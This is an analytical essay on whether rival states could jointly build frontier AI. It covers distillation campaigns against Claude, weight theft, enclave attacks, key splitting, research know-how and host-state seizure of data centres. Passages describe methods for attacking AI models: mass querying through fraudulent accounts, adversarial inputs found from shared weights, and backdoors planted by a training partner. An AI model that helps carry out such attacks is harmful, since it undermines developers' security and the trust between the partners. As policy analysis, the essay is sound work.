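A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, keeps the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model against the owner's terms.

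Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek's weaker model worked examples to imitate. Others had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

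More accusations followed. In February, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions (Just Security). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet known (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September, Anthropic had counted attacks from seven Chinese laboratories since its first report (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed that one case had involved the company's most powerful class of models. At the end of September, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

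Most of this evidence comes from parties with a stake in the matter. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them. The US government supports the companies' claims. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. But its dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. It dates the campaign behind DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the American models it lists as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

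China calls the allegations unfounded and says that the whole industry uses distillation. The second claim has some support. The *South China Morning Post*, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), reported that the American company Thinking Machines had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Moonshot also disputes the claim that it distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, by the blogger ignacyr, reports that the two releases were only 37 days apart, which Moonshot considers too little time to train such a model. The dates don't settle the question, because a developer can add distilled answers in the last stage of training, although 37 days would be very little time to train a model from the beginning.

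The technical evidence suggests that distillation helps a great deal but doesn't replace a developer's own work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews DeepSeek's training of smaller models on the answers of its R1 model. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut a follower's compute needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the compute gap many Chinese developers face. The follower still has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The leader can also withhold its best models from the public.

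Distillation therefore resembles the leakage from factories more than the theft of weights does. It takes time, loses some quality and works better for a recipient that is already capable. It is also very hard to stop, because the model's answers are the product the owner sells. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. That is about 16 gigabytes of text, which would get through the 1-megabit cap in a day and a half, compared with 97 days for the weights. Closing suspicious accounts isn't enough either, because followers also buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with the model.

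### Whether free copying can end a race

Goldstein and Salib base their case for a joint US–China laboratory on the fact that AI models are non-rival, meaning that one party's use of a model leaves just as much for everyone else. This property also makes theft so damaging. A country that gives away a model still has it, unlike a country that gives away a missile. The leader in an AI race could therefore let the other side catch up at any time by sharing its model, at almost no cost, and if it always did so, neither side could win.

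Goldstein and Salib are right that a model file is non-rival, since one government can copy it without depriving the other of it. But the two governments are competing for a lead, and the leader loses whatever relative strength the follower gains. Goldstein and Salib would reply that a losing rival may attack first. That gives a government a good reason to share if it agrees, but not if it believes it can win safely. Easy copying therefore makes their plan feasible, but the motive to share has to come from the fear of war.

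If both governments do want parity, the project is meant to give the partner the model, so "leakage" is no longer the right term. The main worry in the car ventures, that the partner would learn to compete, largely disappears. Goldstein and Salib even welcome gossip among the researchers because it spreads ideas to both sides, whereas a private company would try to prevent it.

The model could still leak to outsiders, which both founders would want to prevent. If a third state or a criminal group obtains it, both lose the lead that justified the project. But each depends on the other's precautions, as Urenco's owners did. For this reason, Forethought lists the larger number of actors among the drawbacks of an international project. In a US–China laboratory, investigators might be able to trace a stolen copy to one country because fine-tuning would have made the American and Chinese versions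 slightly different. That would give each government a reason to be careful, though tracing the copy would not recover it.

The plan is weakest against a partner that secretly improves its own copy. Each government would presumably hold the weights so that it could run its version on its half of the chips. It could then continue to train the model at home, starting from the best one in the world. A rule that separated training from inference would be difficult to enforce because much of the computing in reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts, which is also inference. A secret improvement could also be large. Epoch AI considers that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved efficiency much more than most other innovations. A carmaker that secretly improved a shared design had to sell the result, and its partner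 could buy one and take it apart, whereas a government could use a better model for years without showing it to anyone.

Sharing a base model also lets each side learn a lot about the other's model. Engineers with the weights can search in private, for as long as they like, for inputs that make the model fail, and those inputs often work on versions fine-tuned from it. A partner that takes part in the training could also try to plant such a weakness. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) warns that rivals could hide backdoors in infrastructure they build together, even for joint safety research. The danger would be greater if two armies relied on one jointly trained model.

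### Using the model without holding the file

A pool would need much stronger security than AI companies have publicly claimed. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The first stops amateurs, and the fifth is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company yet met the third, which would probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic claimed strong protection against criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but the claim did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. In a pool of rival states, the partners would have a particular interest in the model, and their seconded staff would be insiders. Forethought's draft treaty nevertheless requires that nobody be able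 to steal the models, even with a state-level cyberattack.

The simplest defence is to keep the weights in one place and give members access only through an interface. Members send requests and receive answers, as customers of AI companies do now. The operator can record the requests, limit their number and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Members of an alliance might accept this, but a rival probably would not, because the operator could read its questions, including military ones, and could quickly end its access.

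A member could also distill the model through an interface, and would be much better placed to do so than a company with fraudulent accounts, because its many requests would be legitimate and show no obvious pattern. The American agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Following that advice would undermine an arrangement between partners, because each member would have to wonder whether it was receiving deliberately worse answers. Fear of receiving an inferior version is also why Goldstein and Salib rejected simple promises to share.

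Hardware-protected computation is meant to let a member run the model on its own premises without being able to read the weights. The weights arrive encrypted. Before the model can run, the member's chip sends the owner a signed statement of which software is loaded, and the owner's system releases the key only if the statement is correct. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. This is a good defence against hackers and dishonest administrators who attack through software.

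It is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. A government would have better equipment and more time. The members would also have to trust whoever makes the chips and controls the keys that sign the statements. For the most advanced chips, that is usually an American company, so China would have to trust its rival's industry not to compromise the system.

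### Dividing the key among the members

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and distributing parts to the founding members, so that nobody can unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible". He mainly wants to prevent the United States from taking over the project once it has produced AGI.

Cryptographers have known how to divide a key in this way since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method. If the key is the number 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it, the designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the 7. One point alone reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. To require six members, the designer replaces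 the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that ensures an individual share reveals nothing about the key.

Forethought's plan has nine founders, so six would have to agree. The United States couldn't unlock the model without five others. But if each founder held one share of the key, any six of the other eight could unlock the model without the United States, even though the plan gives it 52 per cent of the votes, enough to block every major decision. The treaty would forbid this, but the key-sharing scheme wouldn't prevent it. The founders could fix this by always requiring the American share, but that would give the United States a veto over every use of the key.

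A laboratory with only two parents can require the consent of either one or both to unlock the weights. If one is enough, splitting the key protects nobody, and if both are needed, each can deny the model to the other by refusing. Split keys therefore suit a coalition of many members better than a partnership between the United States and China.

Even in a coalition, dividing the key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. A chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the members must first combine their shares and load the weights into working memory. The weights of a popular model would stay there constantly. Forethought's plan would put half of the chips in the United States, and a government that controlled the buildings holding them could try to copy the weights from the running machines without anyone's share of the key. Protected chips would make this harder but,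 as explained above, they are also vulnerable to an owner with physical access. Divided keys are more useful for backups and for a finished model that the members haven't yet decided to use.

MacAskill also wants to give the leaders of every founding member a switch that can shut down the data centres. Cutting the power clears the working memory, so the machines would need the key again. But the shutdown has to happen before the host copies the weights, and the host's engineers are best able to disconnect the switch.

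The members could instead split the model so that no country ever holds all of it. A model passes each token through a long series of layers, so one site could hold the first half of them and another the second, much as GE and its French partner each kept their own section of the engine. A host that seized its site would get only half the model. This would slow the model's answers, because every token has to travel between the sites. A signal takes about 70 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, so an answer of 10,000 tokens, including the model's working, would spend nearly 12 minutes in transit. The machines could serve other users in the meantime, so the delay might be tolerable for research, but not for anything that needs a quick reply. Splitting the model would also not fully protect it from a state with plenty of compute, which could try to train a replacement for the missing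 half.

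## Know-how held by small research teams

A file of model weights shows the number and size of the network's layers, but reveals very little about how the developer produced the weights. Before training, a team has to collect text, remove duplicates and rubbish, and decide how much of the remainder should be computer code, mathematics or conversation. It must also decide how strongly to adjust the weights after each batch of examples, when to move to new material, and what to reward once reinforcement learning begins.

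Some knowledge is not recorded in the model file. Suppose a team tries twenty changes to its recipe and three help. The finished model incorporates those three, but it does not show which seventeen failed. A rival with a copy may then spend months, and a lot of compute, on ideas the first team has already ruled out. Engineers also learn how to keep thousands of chips working on one task for weeks. Senior researchers develop judgement about what to try next, which is valuable when a single large experiment can cost millions of dollars.

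### What people can write down

Researchers can pass on some of this know-how in conversation. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and send in a document or computer file. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes a passage in which they add that some tacit knowledge may be impossible to write down.

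MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) uses the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that even bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. They argue that if every designer stopped work without training a successor, a later team would partly have to reinvent the weapon, even though the documents would survive. In that limited sense, the world could "uninvent" the bomb.

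The early history fits their argument. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union set out to copy it but didn't test one until August 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build its own bomb. Missing skill was only one cause of these delays, since both countries also had to produce plutonium. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists processing plants and a test site, as well as physicists and chemists, among the prerequisites for a nuclear power.

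An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that much of the knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon was explicit. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them access only to unclassified material and asked them for a credible design. They succeeded in about three years, but they never had to build the bomb, and much of the tacit skill would have been needed for that step.

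AI research also involves some knowledge that is easy to explain and some that is hard to explain. The central method behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is to give the model problems with checkable answers, let it write out its working, and reward it when the final answer is right. A competent rival who hears that can start experimenting the same day. It is harder to explain how to choose problems of the right difficulty, or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. A newcomer would probably learn those things faster by working beside someone who has done them.

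### Less tacit than a factory's, except in the largest runs

On the whole, AI know-how looks less tacit than a carmaker's. A training recipe is mostly code, and a copy of the code carries out the same steps on similar machines, whereas someone still has to build a gearbox from its drawing. AI researchers can also test many ideas on a small model within days, while a carmaker may wait years to learn whether a part wears out.

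Rivals reproduce new methods quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published its method, along with two approaches that had failed. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley had used the method to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle for about $30. DeepSeek had absorptive capacity because it had trained large models before R1. It may also have had some help from OpenAI's models, as American accusations of distillation allege, so R1 is weaker evidence of independent reproduction. In 2026, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, which also suggests that rivals reproduce methods quickly, although they may reach similar results in other ways.

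The largest training runs are the main exception. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Few teams have had to diagnose faults at that rate, and small experiments give little practice in doing so. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. The chips were part of the problem, but bringing experts from both companies together did not solve it.

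Even this skill becomes easier to pass on. In a discussion published in April 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people, but that a team of five to ten could now retrain a model like GPT-4. The company had turned much of what it had learned into software. If that is typical, tacit know-how protects a developer mainly at the frontier, and only while the work there is new.

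### What employees take with them

Frontier AI work is also done by few people. A car factory's skill is spread over thousands of workers and suppliers, and workers changing employers accounted for about a third of the measured leakage from the Chinese ventures. In AI, a small group can make a large difference. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with about a dozen researchers, mostly from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and in February 2025 the company released a model close to the best available at the time. xAI also had the money for one of the world's largest clusters of chips, so its researchers were not the only reason for its progress.

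Employers pay for this know-how. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta called an exaggeration. Paying anything near that much makes sense only if the new employer can use much of what a researcher knows. Some of the skill may still be lost in the move because it belongs to a team that is used to working together, as General Motors found when its managers returned from its joint plant with Toyota.

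The law does little to stop this. California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor. A company can sue over trade secrets, but it has to show more than that an employee left. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees to obtain confidential information, including source code. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

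xAI tried again and lost in June. This time the judge found that it had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. That leaves a wide channel open, because an answer about past work can include which experiments failed.

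Prosecutors have a better chance when an employee takes documents. Between May 2022 and April 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal account (US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*). The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

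Ding was therefore selling both the papers and his own experience. Zhisuan did develop a software platform for training models, but a promise to investors is poor evidence that it could have matched Google's. The theft was easy. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, which would pass through a closed network's 1-megabit-per-second limit in less than a minute. A limit that delays the theft of weights by three months does not protect documents like these. Judge Vince Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Ding kept it up for about a year.

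A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He sentenced Ding to about a year in prison on the trade-secret counts. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

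In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, and on the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies investing (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

A pooled project would find it harder to bring such cases, because its seconded researchers would have permission to read most of the documents and would remember the contents when they went home. This would be a particular problem for a partnership of bridge powers, which would have to keep its researchers from taking better-paid jobs at American companies. The car ventures lost many of their staff to their own Chinese parent companies, but an AI partnership could lose researchers to competitors that had contributed nothing to it.

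### What the parents might hold back

Joint ventures are fairly good at passing on tacit know-how when the parent firms want them to. *Managing Joint Ventures* (Beamish and Lupton, 2009) reviews decades of research on this. One of the most cited studies it covers used patents to trace what partners learned in 792 alliances, and found that equity joint ventures transferred knowledge more effectively than other forms of alliance. Beamish and Lupton also advise firms not to look for a partner if they won't give it the resources it needs.

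A parent can hold back in ways that are difficult to prove. It can send its second-best engineers, or send good ones and tell them to save the most promising idea for the parent's own use. Partners could test a contributed method by training two small models, one with it and one without, but they have no such test for a method that nobody mentions, or for a researcher who doesn't warn a colleague that the experiment they are preparing failed last year.

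SEMATECH, a research consortium, faced these problems among companies from a single country. Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 to improve American chip manufacturing after Japanese firms had taken much of the market. The government paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. SEMATECH sold no chips, and its members could still do their own research. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that about 220 of its 400 technical staff came on loan from members, for between 6 and 30 months. Executives said that technology spread most easily through personal contact, but smaller chipmakers complained that they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more.

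SEMATECH originally planned to develop better manufacturing processes in its own plant in Texas, but it shifted money to companies that make chipmaking equipment. Histories of the consortium commonly attribute this shift to members' reluctance to reveal their processes, on which they competed with one another. Projects with the equipment suppliers received under $30 million in 1989 and about $130 million, more than half the budget, in 1991. Better equipment helped every member without requiring any of them to disclose its own methods. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had abandoned its original purpose.

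Irwin and Klenow compared research spending by SEMATECH members and other American chipmakers from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms. They estimated that membership reduced members' research spending, including their payments to SEMATECH, by about 1.4 per cent of sales. That came to about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending. Irwin and Klenow think the members saved this money because they no longer duplicated each other's work.

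The estimate is uncertain. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment of the consortium, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow's published standard errors suggest stronger significance, but their sample included only six of the fourteen members. They also asked the members directly. Of the five that replied, three reported no change in total research spending and two reported a reduction.

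A simple model in the same paper shows when a pool saves its members money. Suppose fourteen equal firms each pay in 1 per cent of their sales and the government doubles the pot, to 28 per cent of one firm's sales. If each dollar the pool spends lets a member cut *θ* dollars of its own research, the member can cut 28*θ* per cent of sales and, after its payment, save 28*θ* − 1 per cent. A saving of 1.4 per cent requires a *θ* of about 0.086. A dollar spent at SEMATECH would thus have replaced less than nine cents of research at any one member, but about $1.20 across all fourteen.

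Without a subsidy, a pool of *N* equal members saves money only if *θ* is greater than 1/*N*. With two parents, each dollar of joint research must therefore replace more than fifty cents of each parent's own research. SEMATECH's research would have fallen far short of that threshold. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory might easily meet it, because both countries would receive the whole base model and neither would need to train another.

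The same arithmetic makes it tempting to contribute little, because a member benefits from the others' payments whatever it pays itself. Irwin and Klenow point out that without a minimum payment, firms would contribute next to nothing. SEMATECH set its minimum at 1 per cent of chip sales, with a floor of $1 million and a cap of $15 million. A founding treaty could set a similar minimum for money, which an auditor can check, but not for good ideas. The pool could therefore have plenty of chips and money but receive only the parents' second-best ideas.

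If AI developers behaved like SEMATECH's members, a pooled project might drift towards work that reveals no member's secrets, such as making chips more reliable or developing safety tests. That would be useful, but it wouldn't produce the world's best model, which Goldstein and Salib's plan requires. Whether this drift happens depends on what members still do outside the project. SEMATECH's members had their own chips to sell. Under Forethought's plan, members would stop training frontier models elsewhere, so they would gain little by withholding ideas unless they expected the pool to fail. Each government in a US–China laboratory might well expect it to fail.

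Goldstein and Salib propose recruiting the best researchers from both countries by offering the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the most resources. Hiring researchers directly should work better than borrowing them, because a researcher whose career depends on the laboratory has less reason to save ideas for a former employer. The field is also small enough for each country to notice if the other's best-known researchers stayed away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on a bomb partly because its physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

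Governments may not let their leading researchers join a pooled project. According to press reports in March 2025, DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Researchers may also refuse to work for a rival state's benefit, or resign later. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company could have lost much of what made it valuable if those employees had left, whereas the owners of a car plant would still have had the plant.

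### When models do the research

AI systems now do part of this research, so less of the know-how may exist only in people's heads. A researcher who abandons an idea may never write down why, but an automated agent works in text, so its instructions, code, results and much of its reasoning can be logged. The developer can train the next model on the successful attempts, which passes some of the skill into the weights. Someone who stole both the weights and the logs would get much of the know-how that a copied model lacks today, including the record of failures.

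A thousand agents that each wrote 50 tokens a second would produce about 6.3 terabytes of logs in a year, six times the size of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. But a thief would not need the full logs. A model could summarize what worked and what didn't, and the summary might be no longer than the documents Ding took.

The developers' figures suggest this shift has begun. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its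 own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. The share of code Claude wrote is also weak evidence of who decided what the code should do.

There is good evidence that people still supply much of the judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI says its staff set the research priorities, and more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle the question, and newer models may do better. For now, engineering skill and the record of failed experiments are moving into files faster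 than the judgement about what to try next.

Automation could make withholding easier to detect inside a pool, since both parents could read the logs of every experiment run there. But it would also give them a new way to withhold. A government that kept a better research model at home could send all its best-known scientists to the joint laboratory and still do its most important work elsewhere. The other parent could not detect this by noticing which scientists were missing.

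## Data centres and chips that a host state can seize

A frontier cluster costs billions of dollars and stays where the project installs it, whereas researchers can go home and a thief can carry a model out on a drive. The host state, where the cluster stands, controls the police, the courts and usually the power grid. The other owners need some reason to believe that the host state won't take the machines, just as foreign companies have long needed one for their mines and factories.

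### The obsolescing bargain

A host country offers low taxes and easy terms to a foreign company that hasn't yet invested, because the company can still take its money elsewhere. Once the company has dug a mine or built a refinery, it can't move what it has built, and it will accept much worse terms before it abandons the site. The host can then raise taxes, demand a share of the business or take it over. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in 1971, and it became known as the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, add that local firms often learn the business in the meantime, so the host needs the foreign company less each year.

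Takeovers were common in Vernon's day. *Debt vs. Foreign Direct Investment* (Schnitzer 1995) cites Stephen Kobrin's count of at least 1,535 cases between 1960 and 1976 in which developing countries forced foreign firms to give up a business. Half were nationalisations and about a third forced sales. But these businesses made up only 4.4 per cent of the foreign direct investment in the countries concerned.

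Almost half of the seizures in manufacturing were in five industries, including food, textiles and footwear, where the technology was old and a local manager could run the plant. Drug and chemical plants, which depended on research and on sister plants abroad, were among the least likely targets. Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, which covers 563 American subsidiaries in 49 countries, found strong evidence of obsolescing bargains in mining and oil, but no built-in tendency towards them in manufacturing. According to a study that Eden and colleagues describe, foreign carmakers in Mexico gained bargaining power after they arrived, because local suppliers had come to depend on them and the government hoped for more technology.

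### Why a foreign owner might give the host a share

A company can also protect its plant by making the host a part-owner. Schnitzer's model explains why this can be worth doing even where no law requires a local partner.

Suppose a plant earns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The foreign company can improve the odds by spending on training and better technology, and raising the probability of success to *q* costs it 50*q*². The host sets a tax that the plant pays only if it succeeds. If the company owns the whole plant, the host does best with a tax of 50. The company then spends enough to give the plant a 50% chance of success. On average the host receives 25 and the company 12.5, before counting what the company paid to build the plant.

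If the host owns half and bears half the spending, part of any tax comes out of its own profit, so its best tax falls to about 33. The company keeps more of each success and raises the chance of success to two in three. The host's average income rises to about 33, while the company's falls slightly, to about 11.

If the host could seize the plant and keep 30, after losses from poorer management and retaliation, it would seize the wholly foreign plant, which brings it only 25, but not the joint venture. By forming the joint venture, the company would give up about a tenth of its income to avoid losing all of it. The numbers are invented, but they follow from Schnitzer's equations.

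Kobrin's data fit this account, since businesses with a local partner faced a much lower risk of forced sale or seizure. Joint ventures were most common among plants that sold to the host's own market, which Schnitzer expects to be the most exposed. That is evidence against the explanation that companies chose partners in places that were already safe. Schnitzer also points out that a host that demands shares without paying for them has already expropriated part of the plant.

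This protection also exposes the company's technology. In *Technology Transfer and Spillovers in International Joint Ventures* (Müller and Schnitzer, 2005), more technology leaks to the host as its share of the venture grows. The host responds by lowering its taxes so that the company will bring better technology. Both end up better off if the company loses less from the leak than the host gains, and worse off if it loses more. Leaks would do less harm in a pooled AI project because its members are supposed to receive the model anyway.

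### A car plant and a data centre

When Renault left Russia in May 2022, it sold its Moscow car plant to the city for a token sum. The city got the building, the machines and the workers, but no modern car to build. By the end of the year the plant was assembling a Chinese company's cars from kits, and the cars carried the old Soviet name Moskvich. A host that seizes a car plant still needs designs, suppliers and managers, and it may have to find a new foreign partner to get them.

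The drug companies in Kobrin's data were safe from seizure partly because their plants were worth little without the parent company's research. A data centre is much less tied to its owner's product. The same chips can train a language model, search for flaws in software or simulate a weapon, and many countries have engineers who could put them to work. If the weights are in the machines' memory and the host can extract them, it also gets a working model that it can run at once.

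Keeping a data centre running is harder than seizing it. It needs power, cooling, spare parts and software updates. Faults are frequent in large clusters, as Meta's Llama 3 training run showed, so a host that couldn't buy replacement parts would lose capacity over time. The chips also lose value quickly, because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity. If the value of a chip's work halved each year, the first year of use would be worth as much as all later years together, so the host would get most of the benefit of a seizure early.

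An owner that still controls a site can also defend itself by stopping work there. *Expropriation and Control Rights* (Schnitzer, 1996) analyses a company that can respond to high taxes by moving production abroad. This threat restrains the host, but it stops working if moving is almost free. The company then has little reason to keep paying the host in future, so the host may as well take everything now. AI work is extremely easy to move, since an operator can send users' requests to another country's data centre within seconds. A host that expects to be left with idle chips in any dispute has a reason to seize them first.

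### When seizure pays

Schnitzer's condition for seizure can be rearranged to show what the other owners have to get right. Seizure pays when

*S* > *V* + *C*

where *S* is what sole use of the seized assets would be worth to the host over their remaining life, *V* is what its share of the continuing venture would be worth, and *C* is the cost of the other owners' retaliation.

In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would host half of the project's compute and hold 52 per cent of its equity. If the other eight founders split the remaining compute and their combined 15 per cent of the equity equally, each would host 6.25 per cent of the compute and own about 1.9 per cent of the project. The table sets the value of the whole project at 100 and assumes that a given share of the chips yields the same share of the value. It also includes two versions of a US–China laboratory in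 which each country owns half.

| Host | *S*: sole use of the chips on its soil | *V*: its share of the venture | Retaliation needed to deter seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Forethought's plan | 50 | 52 | None |
| Each other founder, Forethought's plan | 6.25 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Sole host of a US–China laboratory | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Either host, with half the chips each | 50 | 50 | None |

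On these figures, the small founders have more reason than the United States to seize their sites, because each would host over three times as much of the compute as it owned. Giving hosts equity in proportion to the compute they host would remove that incentive, and would also change how votes are divided, since votes follow equity.

However, the assumption that value is proportional to chips is probably wrong in both directions. A small founder that seized its site would face a project with fifteen times as much compute, and would lose access to the project's future models and to new chips. If the seized chips were worth less than 30 per cent of their proportional value, seizing them would leave the founder worse off even if nobody retaliated.

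Sole control could be worth far more to the United States than half the project, because it would no longer need other founders' consent for major decisions and could add the chips in American companies' own data centres, which far outnumber those in the rest of the G7. If sole control were worth twice the proportional figure, *S* would be 100, and the United States would have to lose 48 through retaliation to be deterred. MacAskill's safeguards are meant to prevent such a takeover.

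A pooled project hosted by the United States would be an obsolescing bargain of the kind Vernon described. At first, the United States would want its partners' money, talent and chipmaking equipment. Once the partners had paid and the data centres were running, they would have less to offer, while the models would be worth more each year. The suppliers would keep some leverage because chips age and need replacing. But an embargo on new equipment does its damage over several years, and a host that believed AGI was close would care mostly about the first year.

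### Switches that other countries hold

Forethought's kill switches are meant to reduce *S*. If the other founders have a probability *p* of disabling the site before the host can stop them, the host can expect only (1 − *p*)*S* from a seizure. When sole control is worth 100 to the United States and its share is worth 52, seizure without any other retaliation is worthwhile only if *p* is below 48 per cent, so a switch that worked half the time would be enough to deter the United States. A small founder whose chips kept their proportional value would need a switch that worked at least 70 per cent of the time.

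The threat is also fairly believable. A company that idles its own plant to punish a host loses the plant's income, whereas the founders would be disabling machines they had already lost. They might still hesitate if they expected the host to treat the shutdown as an attack. The switches would also not disable American companies' other data centres, which could still run any copy of the weights that the host had already taken.

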